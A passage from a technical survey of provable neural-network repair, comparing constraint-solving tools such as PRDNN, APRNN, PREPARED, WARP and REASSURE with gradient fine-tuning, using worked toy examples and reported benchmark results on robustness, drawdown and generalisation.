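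Some repair problems are infeasible however tight the bounds are. A linear last layer that gives two feature vectors the same label also gives that label to every vector on the line segment between them. If the feature vector of a clean input from another class lies on the segment between two feature vectors that the ball really produces, no edit to the last layer can classify both the whole ball and the clean input correctly.

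Sampling can often distinguish these cases. The repairer draws inputs from each ball, computes their features, and solves the program with only those points in place of the boxes. The points all belong to the true feature sets, so if this program is also infeasible, no last-layer edit can meet all the requirements. If it has a solution, the boxes may be the only obstacle. When both programs have solutions, the sampled program gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest true repair, and the box program gives an upper bound.

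Goldberger and colleagues base a complete method on the lower limit. In each round of the repair loop described earlier, they make the smallest change that corrects the finite list, then use a verifier to find the next counterexample. If the loop ends with a proof, the edit is the smallest that satisfies the whole specification, because correcting the list alone requires a change that large. The loop may take many rounds, and each one needs a verifier that can decide whether the specification holds.

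A program can also be infeasible because it has too many requirements, even when the bounds are exact. With two classes, only d and b affect the label, so a text classifier with 768 features has 769 numbers to adjust. These are enough to give any desired labels to 769 inputs, unless the inputs' features are linearly related, but they may not be enough for more inputs. One experiment in *WARP* has 908 inputs, 108 to repair and 800 to preserve, which is more than 769. This is consistent with the paper's reason for editing the layer before the last.

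If the program is infeasible, the repairer can split each ball into smaller boxes, compute tighter bounds, reduce ε, drop some requirements or edit an earlier layer. Slack variables help to show which requirements to drop. *WARP* adds a non-negative slack variable to each repair inequality to measure how far the edit falls short, and penalizes this slack in the objective. The preservation inequalities have no slack, and the solver returns weights whenever they have a solution. However, an input with too much slack stays misclassified, so the result counts as a repair only for the inputs that pass a check afterwards.

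### Replacing the box with a tighter shape

A box does not capture relations between the features. In the worked example, suppose bound propagation also proves that h₂ ≤ h₁ + 0.1 throughout the ball. This excludes the corner (1.0, 1.2), and the worst margin of the original network becomes −0.1, at (1.0, 1.1). The smallest repair now raises d₂ by only 1/11, to −10/11. The value at the clean input (0.9, 1.0) is then about −0.009, so the network still classifies it correctly without any preservation constraint. With the plain box, repairing the ball and holding this input at the boundary required a total change of 0.9, about ten times as much.

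The formula with r·|d| works only for boxes. Linear programming duality gives the worst case for tighter shapes. Multiplying the region's inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them can prove a lower bound on a linear function over the region. In the example, adding 10/11 times h₁ + 0.1 − h₂ ≥ 0 to 1/11 times h₁ − 1 ≥ 0 gives h₁ − (10/11)h₂ ≥ 0, which is the required margin condition. Duality guarantees that the best multipliers give the true minimum over the region. The repair program can therefore treat the multipliers as unknowns and solve for the new weights together with the multipliers that prove their margin. Its conditions are all linear and no longer contain the varying features.

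*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* implements both versions in a tool called ProF. Its specifications require a network to give the same answer to everyone in a group of people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender or age. Either answer is acceptable, so the program needs one yes-or-no variable per group. This makes it a mixed-integer program, which is harder to solve. A robustness specification fixes the label in advance, so it doesn't need these variables.

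The tighter version of ProF bounds each feature by linear functions of the input. Its weight change can never be larger than the box version's, because the tighter region lies inside the box, so every edit that works for the box also works for the region. In the experiments, it gave smaller weight changes and more accurate networks. However, it needs many multipliers, with two per input and two per feature for each rival class. For the MNIST network with 784 pixels and 100 features, that is 1,768 multipliers per rival class and nearly 16,000 per ball. The fairness experiments used tables of personal data with far fewer inputs.

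ProF made all 100 groups in the repair set provably fair in each of nine settings that varied one protected attribute. Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, and a repair took 18 seconds. These results are not due to the last-layer program alone, because ProF first retrains the feature extractor by gradient descent to narrow the boxes. The duality argument applies directly to robustness, but this retraining does not, because it pulls the features of a group together without regard to the correct label.

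### Repairing lists of points

Most of the practical experience with last-layer solving comes from point-wise repair. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) applied it to poisoned and adversarial images, repairing one class at a time. It scored each weight leading into the class's logit by comparing the weight's average contribution on misclassified and correctly classified inputs, and allowed only the five highest-scoring weights to change. A general-purpose solver, z3, found changes to these five that corrected a handful of chosen inputs. *NNrepair* then combined the ten edited versions of the network, one per class.

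On an MNIST network, the best last-layer repair raised accuracy on adversarial test images from 28.4% to 38.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain on adversarial images was only 0.27 points. The adversarial images came from a single fast attack with ε = 0.05, and the researchers did not report attacking the repaired network again. These figures therefore probably overstate its robustness.

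Usman and colleagues say that their method gives no formal guarantees. The solver's new weights for one class do guarantee the right label on the inputs used to find them, but only if the other classes' weights stay the same. The combination that worked best on the MNIST network applied all ten edits at once, which breaks that condition. The researchers also found that using more inputs or freeing more weights often left the solver with no solution. Freeing more weights cannot by itself remove a solution, because the extra weights could stay unchanged. The added inputs or other limits on the changes are more likely to be the cause.

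A linear program over all the last layer's weights avoids these restrictions, but it becomes large when there are many classes. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur worked with classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information between them. One of them, ViT-B/16, passes 768 features to its last layer, so the standard program has 769,000 weights and biases to find. With 700 images to correct, it also has about 699,000 inequalities. It took 28,115 seconds on this task and ran out of memory on larger ones.

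Their tool, PRoViT, changes only the weights and biases of the classes that appear in the repair set. All other logits keep their old values, so one extra inequality per image, which puts the correct logit above the highest of these, covers all the unedited classes. The 700 images came from 14 classes, which reduces the program to 10,766 unknowns and about 9,800 inequalities. It took 261 seconds, with almost the same effect on accuracy. The reduced program can fail where the standard program succeeds, because it has to raise the correct logit above the old maximum even if lowering a wrong logit would be enough. Nawas and colleagues nevertheless found it sufficient in practice.

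PRoViT has three variants. One solves only the reduced linear program. Another fine-tunes the last layer by gradient descent until it classifies every listed image correctly. The third fine-tunes for one iteration, then uses the linear program to correct any images that are still misclassified. The table compares them on 2,000 images from four classes, altered to imitate fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness. Drawdown is measured on the standard ImageNet validation images, and the gain is the rise in accuracy on other altered images of the same four classes. All figures are percentage points.

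| Network | Drawdown: program | Drawdown: fine-tuning | Drawdown: both | Gain: program | Gain: fine-tuning | Gain: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| DeiT (transformer) | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 50.0 |
| ResNet152 (convolutional) | 11.28 | 77.92 | 77.87 | 52.9 | 56.6 | 55.9 |
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 1.03 | 56.01 | 45.97 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 52.7 |

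On the transformers, the linear program did the least damage, fine-tuning generalized best to new images, and the combination of the two fell in between. Restricting the edit to the last layer was essential. When Nawas and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of ViT-L/32 until it classified the same images correctly, its clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to about 0.2%.

The researchers conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers better than convolutional networks, but they don't explain why. The evidence is strong for ResNet152, which lost 11 points of accuracy even with the linear program and nearly all its accuracy with fine-tuning. It is weaker for VGG19, which lost only one point with the linear program alone. The convolutional networks also started with lower accuracy on the repair set, about 7–12% against 16–24% for the transformers, so they had more errors to correct.

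These repair sets have little variety for their size. Each class contributes 500 images, made from only five photographs by combining four weather effects, five levels of severity and five rotations, so the 2,000 images in the table come from 20 photographs. The generalisation set uses the other 45 photographs of each class, so it is a fair test of whether the repair carries over to new pictures.

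The choice of classes also matters. When the repair set contained five images from each of 400 classes, the linear program took 42 hours on ViT-L/32 and raised accuracy on similar images by 5.4 points. Fine-tuning took 53 seconds and raised it by 11.5 points, but its drawdown was 5.7 points, compared with 0.12 for the linear program. A user who can tolerate some lost accuracy might reasonably prefer fine-tuning in this case.

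One result from the same experiments suggests that minimizing the size of an edit does not always minimize drawdown. On a version of DeiT cut down to 50 classes, with 1,200 images to repair, the standard program had a drawdown of 8.0 points and the reduced program 0.9. Yet the standard program's minimal edit should have been no larger, because every solution of the reduced program is also feasible for the standard one. The two programs had similar drawdown in the other nine tests of this kind, so the case is unusual, but it is a reason to use a validation set to choose between candidate edits.

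PRoViT's guarantee covers only the listed images. Replacing each image with a box would give a region-wise guarantee if useful bounds on the features are available. The approach may also depend on the task, since *WARP* reports that fine-tuning followed by a solver does not transfer to transformers that classify text, because the solver step destroys the generalisation gained from fine-tuning.

### A closed-form relative: rank-one editing

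Rank-one editing computes a single-layer change from a formula, without a solver. It came from work on image generators, and researchers later applied it to classifiers. Yang and colleagues use it to correct backdoors and misleading cues. They treat a layer as a memory that maps each feature vector, called a key, to an output vector, called a value. To give the key k\* a new value v\*, they replace the weights W with

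W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

The columns of K are the keys of ordinary inputs. If the layer is linear, setting Λ = (v\* − Wk\*)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) makes it map k\* exactly to v\*. Among all weight changes that do so, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the layer's outputs on the keys in K. The linear program instead limits the size of the weight change.

In the two-class example, suppose an attack finds a counterexample with features (1.0, 1.1), where the margin is −0.1, and K contains the clean inputs (0.9, 1.0) and (1.3, 0.7). Raising the margin at the counterexample to zero gives d ≈ (0.906, −0.824). Both clean inputs keep their labels, although the value at (0.9, 1.0) is now only −0.008. But the worst margin in the box is still −0.08, at the corner (1.0, 1.2), because the formula doesn't account for the rest of the box.

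The formula does not guarantee that clean inputs are protected either, because it keeps only the total squared change small, and a single input close to the boundary can still cross it. Yang and colleagues also point out that the edit disturbs existing behaviour more if k\* lies outside the span of the keys in K. They avoid this in their own setting because the network has already trained on inputs with the backdoor trigger or misleading cue. An adversarial input that was not used in training may lie outside that span. Rank-one editing can still provide a first attempt at a repair that needs little computation, but only a verifier can establish whether the ball is robust afterwards.

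## Constraint solving across several layers

Changing only the last layer gives a linear program because each logit is a weighted sum of features that the edit does not change. Changing an earlier layer also changes the features, so the logits are no longer linear in the unknown weights. Researchers have recovered a solvable program by changing the network's architecture, preventing neurons from switching on or off, replacing the outputs with bounds, or solving an approximate problem and checking the answer.

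### Why an earlier layer makes the problem nonlinear

The toy network's first hidden neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the repairer changes its weight on x₁ from 1 to 1 + δ. At the counterexample (0.6, 0.4) the second neuron is off, so the logit of B is max(0, 0.2 + 0.6δ). As δ decreases, this logit falls linearly to zero at δ = −1/3, where the first neuron switches off, and then stays at zero. At (0.4, 0.6) the first neuron is off when δ = 0 and switches on once δ exceeds 0.5. Because the switching point depends on the input, a solver has to choose between two formulas for every neuron on every input. With 100 neurons and 100 inputs, that makes 10,000 binary choices.

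The other obstacle is the products of unknowns described earlier, which Goldberger and colleagues avoided by editing a single layer. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) also change the weights of only one layer, but they change the biases of that layer and every later one. This creates no products of unknowns because the weights that multiply those biases stay fixed.

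### Separate weights for switching and for values

A weight in a ReLU network helps determine which neurons are on and changes the values that active neurons pass forward. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects in PRDNN by copying the network into an activation channel and a value channel, which both receive the input. The activation channel runs as usual. A neuron in the value channel passes its value forward if the corresponding neuron in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise, whatever the sign of its own value. The two channels start with the same weights, so the decoupled network initially computes exactly what the original did. The repair then changes only the value channel.

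For a fixed input, the pattern of active neurons is now constant. Each ReLU in the value channel multiplies by 1 or 0, and the logits come from a chain of multiplications in which only one matrix is unknown. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linearity theorem follows: for any input, the output of a decoupled network is a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the value channel. If Δ is the change to that layer, the output at x is exactly

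N(x) + JₓΔ,

where N(x) is the original output and Jₓ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's weights. Each required label becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ, and a linear program finds the smallest Δ. The theorem also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value channel replaces the curve with its tangent at the point that the activation channel supplies.

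A second theorem extends the method to regions. The boundaries between activation patterns depend only on the activation channel, so the repair does not move them. The network is linear between these boundaries, and a linear function satisfies an inequality throughout a polytope if it does so at every corner. In the toy network, the line x₁ = x₂ cuts the ball around (0.5, 0.5) into two triangles, and correcting the corners of both triangles, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, makes the whole ball robust.

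A drawback is that the repaired network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Suppose the repairer sets δ = −0.25 in the value channel, which lowers the logit of B at (0.6, 0.4) to 0.05 and corrects that point. Just to one side of (0.5, 0.5), where x₁ is slightly larger than x₂, the first neuron is on and contributes 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.125. Just to the other side, it is off and contributes nothing. The logit therefore jumps at the boundary, which cannot happen in a ReLU network. This is why a corner shared by two linear regions counts as two key points, one for each side. The extra computation is modest. Tao and colleagues timed a small digit classifier on 10,000 images at 0.2 seconds before a PRDNN repair and 0.35 seconds after it. A verifier would also have to support the two-channel form to check the result.

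The number of key points limits what PRDNN can repair. For a region with n dimensions and a network with m neurons, the number of linear regions should in theory grow like mⁿ. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore work with line segments and flat two-dimensional pieces. In one experiment, they used 100 segments, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it, and required the network to label every image along each segment correctly. This produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on a full test set of foggy digits by 46.0 points, with a drawdown of 5.9. Repairing the second-to-last layer took 11 minutes and raised accuracy by 42.9 points, with a drawdown of 2.4.

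Fine-tuning on points sampled from the same segments gained 60.0 points with a drawdown of 3.2 at one learning rate, and 37.7 points with a drawdown of 31.4 at another. When well tuned, it generalised better, but it gave no guarantee for the unsampled points on each segment, and a user could not have known in advance which learning rate would work.

In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a version of SqueezeNet, cut down to nine classes, on 752 photographs that modern classifiers often get wrong. They tried ten layers. They found a repair for seven, proved that the linear program had no solution for two, and ran out of time on one. The best drawdown was 5.3 points, against 13.4 and 15.4 for two fine-tuning runs. But they chose the best layer by its drawdown on the test images, so the 5.3 is somewhat optimistic.

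The original network may still be repairable when the program is infeasible, because an ordinary edit can also move the boundaries between linear regions. Tao and colleagues give an example with one input and one output, where the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three points lie in one linear region, and no straight line meets all the conditions, so PRDNN fails even though a repair exists.

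### Fixing which neurons are on

Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, keeps the original architecture and adds inequalities to prevent neurons from switching on or off. For every neuron affected by the edit and every listed input, these inequalities keep the value entering the ReLU on a chosen side of zero, so the logits are linear in the unknowns. In the toy network, correcting (0.6, 0.4) with the first neuron on requires 0.2 + 0.6δ ≥ 0 and 0.2 + 0.6δ ≤ 0.1, ignoring the safety margin γ. Any δ between −1/3 and −1/6 satisfies both.

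Setting δ = −0.5 would also correct the point, by switching the neuron off, but the program excludes this value. So although every solution is a valid repair, the program can miss some repairs. APRNN takes each pattern from a reference point, and the user can try other reference points. When Tao and colleagues replaced the first reference point in their three-point example with one from another linear region, APRNN found a repair.

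Repairing a region takes two stages. The first changes the weights until the network has one activation pattern in each region. The second corrects the labels at the region's corners, which then also corrects all the points between them. The toy network's ball crosses the boundary x₁ = x₂, so it needs the first stage. Raising the first neuron's bias to 0.2 and lowering the second's to −0.2 keeps the first neuron on and the second off throughout the ball. The logit of B in the ball becomes x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, which ranges from 0 to 0.4. Reducing the weight from h₁ into B to 0.2 then lowers the logit's maximum to 0.08 and makes the smallest margin 0.02. The outside input (0.7, 0.3) keeps its correct label B, though its margin is also only 0.02.

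APRNN's first stage makes the network linear inside a ball, which robustness does not require. A robust classifier can be nonlinear there as long as the label stays the same. Making it linear is likely to require more weight change as the ball gets larger and as more neurons come after the edit.

The number of corners is a harder limit. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so letting 16 pixels vary gives the 65,536 mentioned earlier. Tao and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1 and with a time limit of 20,000 seconds. With 16 free pixels, the repair took 13,193 seconds on average. Each corner adds about 100 conditions on the neurons and nine on the labels to the final program, so one such box needs roughly seven million inequalities, and each additional pixel doubles that number. They also divided the whole image into groups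 of pixels that had to change together. With 14 groups, or 16,384 corners, the repair took 18,552 seconds. Drawdown stayed below one point in both tests, so the obstacle was computation.

APRNN works well when a region has few corners, even in a high-dimensional space. In one test, each region consisted of seven rotations of a foggy digit 8 and all the blends of those seven images. APRNN made the network provably correct on five such regions in 59 seconds, and accuracy on clean digits rose by 0.07 points. However, a blend of two rotated images looks like a double exposure rather than a digit at an angle in between, so the proof does not cover every angle between the seven.

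The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each have only five inputs. Tao and colleagues divided the valid input space of one network into 27,600 pieces and used APRNN to repair them all together in 102 seconds. The edited network provably meets all five of its safety properties wherever they apply. PRDNN cannot take five-dimensional regions, so on a smaller task with 24 boxes they gave it 1,368 sampled points instead. PRDNN took 848 seconds, and the resulting network still violated the specification. APRNN repaired the full boxes in 56 seconds.

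The two tools are easier to compare on lists of points. The table gives Tao and colleagues' results for correcting 100 foggy digits on three networks. It also includes REASSURE, which adds patches instead of changing weights, and a lookup table that stores the right answers. Each entry gives the drawdown in percentage points, the gain in accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits, and the repair time.

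| Network (layers × width) | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.28 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.13 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 490 s | 0 / 0 / under 1 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.72 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.55 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 1,503 s | 0 / 0 / under 1 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.38 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.92 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 15,356 s | 0 / 0 / under 1 s |

APRNN did less damage than PRDNN and generalised better on every network, although it was slower on the two deeper ones. The tools edited different layers on two of the three networks, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Tao and colleagues reimplemented PRDNN for the comparison and used the same specifications and networks for both tools. On two large ImageNet classifiers, APRNN corrected 50 images with a drawdown of at most 1.33 points, while PRDNN ran out of memory.

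Activation functions with curved sections make repair harder for APRNN. Hardswish, which some image classifiers use in place of ReLU, is linear only for inputs below −3 or above 3, so APRNN has to push the input of every affected neuron into one of those ranges for every listed point. Repairing 50 foggy digits on a 3 × 100 Hardswish network caused a drawdown of 25.6 points, compared with 1.28 points for 100 digits on the ReLU network of the same size.

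### Bounds that depend on the new weights

A method that does not use the region's corners must bound the output over the whole region, and an ordinary verifier cannot do this while the weights are unknown. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) expresses the bounds as linear functions of the new weights. Its tool, PREPARED, puts those bounds into a linear program that grows polynomially with the network's size.

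In the toy network, for example, the first hidden neuron has unknown weights a and b and an unknown bias β. Over the ball, x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the largest value of ax₁ is 0.6a if a is positive and 0.4a if it is negative. To cover both cases, the program adds a variable v₁ with v₁ ≥ 0.4a and v₁ ≥ 0.6a. It also adds a variable v₂ for bx₂, with v₂ ≥ 0.4b and v₂ ≥ 0.6b. The sum v₁ + v₂ + β is then an upper limit on the value entering the ReLU. The last-layer program handled |d| in the same way.

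The ReLU needs two more inequalities. If u₁ is the upper limit on h₁, the program requires u₁ ≥ v₁ + v₂ + β and u₁ ≥ 0. These describe the highest possible output exactly, without assuming whether the neuron is on. A lower limit is harder to express because it must be at most the larger of two numbers, which is an either/or condition. PREPARED instead sets the lower limit on the output to the lower limit on the input multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, which the user fixes beforehand. If the input lies between 0.1 and 0.3, a constant of 0 gives a lower limit of 0 on the output, although the true minimum is 0.1.

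In later layers, the limits on a neuron's inputs are also unknowns, so multiplying them by unknown weights would again create products of unknowns. PREPARED keeps the weights in these layers fixed and changes only the biases. An upper limit on a later neuron combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights.

With the original weights, the upper limit on the logit of B is 0.4, as before. Proving a margin of 0.02 requires lowering that limit to 0.08. The smallest total change that does so is 0.32, but several edits have this size. Lowering each of the two hidden biases by 0.16 makes the network robust throughout the ball and keeps the outside input (0.7, 0.3) correctly labelled, with a logit of 0.24 for B. Lowering B's own bias by 0.32 gives the same provable margin but reduces B's logit on that input to 0.08, which changes its label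 to the wrong one. Tao and Thakur's formulation minimises only the size of the change, so it could return either edit. Adding a constraint that preserves the input's correct label would rule out the second.

The bounds are intervals, so they are loose, as described earlier. The general formulation also bounds the correct logit and each rival separately, which makes the bound on the margin even looser, as in the last-layer example. PREPARED reduces this looseness by editing only the last few layers and using a tighter verifier to bound their inputs. Any solution proves that the repaired network is locally robust, but the program can be infeasible even when a repair exists.

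Tao and Thakur first tested PREPARED on problems from VNN-COMP 2022, an earlier round of the verification contest. The task was to edit a network that violated a property and prove, within 600 seconds, that the edited network met it. PREPARED solved all 423 problems, each in at most 45 seconds. APRNN solved 117 when an attack supplied counterexamples and a verifier checked the result. DL2, a gradient method that turns logical conditions into a loss, solved 185 with the same verifier. When the task was to make each network meet all its listed properties within an hour, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems, APRNN 48 and DL2 45.

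These counts show that the linear program usually has a solution, but the contest provides no data for measuring accuracy. Each parameter could change by up to 10, a loose limit for weights that are typically much smaller than 1. A network that gives almost the same output for every input could satisfy many such properties, so these results do not show that the edited networks remained useful.

The image experiments do measure accuracy. Tao and Thakur took 50 misclassified foggy images from CIFAR-10 and 50 from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and required the network to give the correct label throughout a ball around each image. SABR and STAPS in the table are methods for training robust networks. Tao and Thakur ran them with a verifier until the proof succeeded. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves the correct label throughout the ball.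 The foggy variants are 200 versions of the same 50 images with other amounts of fog.

| Data and radius | Method | Balls proved | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Foggy variants correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5/255 | Before repair | 0/50 | 79.24% | 75.77% | – | – |
| | PREPARED | 50/50 | 75.25% | 71.45% | 189/200 | 88 s |
| | APRNN | 5/50 | 78.96% | 75.14% | 113/200 | 20 s |
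| | DL2 | 50/50 | 73.59% | 70.42% | 197/200 | 4,780 s |
| | SABR | 50/50 | 57.10% | 52.72% | 200/200 | 38 s |
| | STAPS | 50/50 | 57.38% | 54.26% | 197/200 | 15 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Before repair | 0/50 | 28.85% | 20.46% | – | – |
| | PREPARED | 50/50 | 28.16% | 16.80% | 149/200 | 663 s |
| | APRNN | 12/50 | 28.75% | 18.61% | 115/200 | 417 s |
| | DL2 | 47/50 | 22.83% | 15.06% | 190/200 | 14,400 s (limit) |
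| | SABR | 50/50 | 20.24% | 13.38% | 192/200 | 230 s |
| | STAPS | 50/50 | 20.84% | 13.14% | 191/200 | 112 s |

Among the methods that proved robustness on all 50 balls, PREPARED lost the least clean and certified accuracy on both datasets. APRNN kept more accuracy but left most of the balls unproved. However, PREPARED corrected the fewest foggy variants of any method that met the full specification, and on TinyImageNet the gap was about 40 images. Since the variants were made from the repaired photographs, this test gives little evidence about new photographs.

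The balls are very small. A radius of 0.5/255 is half a grey level, so each CIFAR-10 ball contains no 8-bit image other than the original. Chi and colleagues used radii 8 and 16 times as large on the same dataset. Both networks had also already been trained with SABR, which makes tight bounds easier to obtain. The results show that constraint solving can scale to networks with 17 and 52 million parameters, but not that it can repair ordinary networks at the usual radii.

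The text experiment used a 12-layer BERT transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each ball surrounded the numerical encoding of a sentence. Tao and Thakur used all the sentences their verifier could handle, 66 at a radius of 0.0001 and 26 at 0.0005. PREPARED obtained proofs for all of them, while clean accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52% at the smaller radius and 82.42% at the larger. However, the verifier had already proved 60 of the 66 before the edit, and 24 or 25 of the 26 (the paper gives both figures), so the repair had to fix at most eight cases across the two sets. The result is still informative because DL2 and APRNN both ended with fewer proofs than the unedited network at the larger radius, as did DL2 at the smaller one.

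### Approximating the effect of the edit

*WARP* tackles the layer before the last in text transformers without fixing activation patterns or bounding outputs. It approximates the margin with a straight line around the current weights, solves for an edit, and then repeats the process from the new weights. If v is the vector of features entering the layer, z is the layer's output before the activation function σ, and w_y and w_c are the last-layer weights of the correct class and its strongest rival, a weight change ΔW alters the margin by approximately

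(w_y − w_c) · (σ′(z) ∘ ΔWv),

where ∘ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For ReLU this is exact until a neuron switches. For tanh it is only an approximation, which becomes less accurate as the edit grows.

The edit is confined to two directions, which the method recomputes from the weight matrix in each round. The vector β holds the edit's coefficients. The quadratic program minimises (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λΣξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the slack for input i, and ρ and λ are chosen constants. With 768 features and two directions, β has 1,536 entries, although the paper reports 3,072 parameters. 1,536 is far fewer than the number of weights in the layer, but about twice the 769 numbers available in a two-class last layer. The experiments took four to six rounds.

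The paper gives three guarantees for individual samples:

- If the process finishes before its limit on rounds, every repaired input has a margin of at least 1.0.
- Every input in the preservation set keeps a margin of at least 0.3, provided the straight-line approximation holds.
- Every repaired input keeps its label if the features entering the edited layer move by no more than a certified Euclidean distance.

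The first guarantee is firm because the stopping rule tests the real network. The second is weaker. On a sentiment task, 2 of 800 preserved inputs fell below the required margin for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 14 of 800 did for BERT, though all kept their labels.

The certified distance is the margin divided by 2L, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the logits can change. *WARP* computes L by multiplying the spectral norms of the last two weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. This calculation leaves out the transformer blocks before the edited layer, so the certified distance does not translate into permitted changes to the text. Translating it would require bounds through all the earlier blocks.

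On the sentiment task, the median distance was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Much of this difference existed before the solver ran, because the spectral norm of BERT's layer was six times that of DistilBERT's. In random tests, labels first changed at 25 to 400 times the certified distance. But random changes are seldom in the worst direction, so the bound may be less pessimistic than these ratios suggest.

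*WARP* corrected every input in its four repair sets. On the sentiment task, accuracy on new adversarial texts rose from about 23% to 69.0% for DistilBERT and 64.7% for BERT. A gradient-trained adapter on the same layer reached 56.7% and 60.0%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about six or seven points, compared with less than one for the adapter. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, clean accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points, and accuracy on new attacks reached 44.1% and 47.9%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

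### Leaving the weights alone

A patch avoids the nonlinear problem by adding a correction to the output and leaving every trained weight unchanged. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) add one patch for each linear region that contains a known error. The original network is linear within each region, so adding a suitable linear function is enough to correct the output there. A second small network, called the support network, applies the full correction inside the region and fades it out beyond the boundary, so outputs away from the region stay the same.

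Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, therefore has the best possible drawdown in the table above, but no generalisation. Fu and Li point out that a patch corrects undetected errors in the same linear region as the known one, but the regions around the 100 repaired digits were apparently too small for this to help with any of the 9,000 others. On this test, REASSURE did no better than the lookup table and took between eight minutes and more than four hours.

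Patches also make the network much larger. On the 3 × 100 digit network, which has 89,610 parameters, each patched region adds 164,851 more. When Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions of the 9 × 100 network, it grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image. An ε-ball around an image can cross far more than 500 regions, and REASSURE has no way to list them, so it cannot practically make a whole ball robust.

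Tao and colleagues also dispute the word "sound" in the paper's title. They agree that REASSURE always finds a correct patch for a single input. But if two listed inputs in one linear region have conflicting requirements, it returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict. Repair can also fail when neighbouring regions have different requirements, because their corrections overlap at the shared boundary.

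PatchPro, by Chi and colleagues, adds one patch per ball, so the number of patches grows with the size of the repair set, not with the number of linear regions a ball crosses. But the network then needs a rule to decide which patch, if any, applies to a new input. A proof about one patched ball holds in use only if this rule selects the right patch for every input in the ball.

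## Editing weights by gradient descent with a verifier in the loop

Gradient descent needs only a differentiable loss, whereas constraint solvers need conditions that are linear in the unknown weights. Gradient descent therefore works with any common activation function and can change several layers at once. However, it does not prove that the repaired network is robust, so a verifier has to do that afterwards.

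### Fine-tuning the last layers

The simplest method collects counterexamples with an attack, freezes the early layers and continues training the rest. PRoViT's fine-tuning variant did this with the last layer alone. Let C be the list of counterexamples with their correct labels, P the preservation set, θ the editable weights and θ₀ their original values. A typical loss is

L(θ) = average of ℓ over C + λ · (average of ℓ over P) + μ‖θ − θ₀‖².

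Here ℓ measures how far the network is from labelling one input correctly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), where z_y is the correct logit and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Cross-entropy shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training never stops by itself. The hinge loss, max(0, γ − margin), is zero once the margin reaches γ. λ sets how strongly the clean inputs count, and μ sets the penalty for moving away from the original weights.

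If only a linear last layer changes, L is convex for either choice of ℓ, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest value of L. If several layers change, the result also depends on the starting point and the step size.

In the toy network, let C contain the counterexample (0.6, 0.4) and P the outside input (0.7, 0.3), with the hinge loss, γ = 0.02, λ = 1 and μ = 0. At first only the counterexample contributes to the loss. The gradient is 0.2 for the weight on h₁ and zero for the weight on h₂, because h₂ is zero at that input. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step lowers the weight on h₁ by 0.1. After six steps it reaches 0.4, where both inputs have the required margin, so the loss is zero.

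With a learning rate of 5, the first step takes the weight from 1 to 0. This corrects the counterexample but makes the network give the outside input the label A. The clean term then pushes the weight up to 2, and the next two steps bring it back to 1 and then 0, so training cycles forever. A stopping rule that tested only the counterexample would have accepted the weight of 0. A safer rule requires the margin on every listed counterexample, checks accuracy on the validation set, and limits the number of steps.

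The weight penalty can also prevent a repair. With μ above 1/6, the loss in this example is lowest when the first weight is 1 − 0.1/μ. At μ = 0.5 this weight is 0.8, which leaves the counterexample with a margin of −0.06. Minimizing the loss corrects the counterexample only if μ is below 0.2.

The clean term is necessary even when the weight change is small. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the intended input but makes the network misclassify another. The paper therefore defines the best repair as the one with the lowest original training loss among those that meet the specification, rather than the one with the smallest weight change.

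A loss of zero on the listed inputs does not prove that the network is correct throughout the ball. The six steps above end at the one-point fix from the first section, which still has a counterexample at (0.4, 0.6). Further training on the same list would never remove it, because no listed input activates h₂.

### Verifying, correcting and repeating

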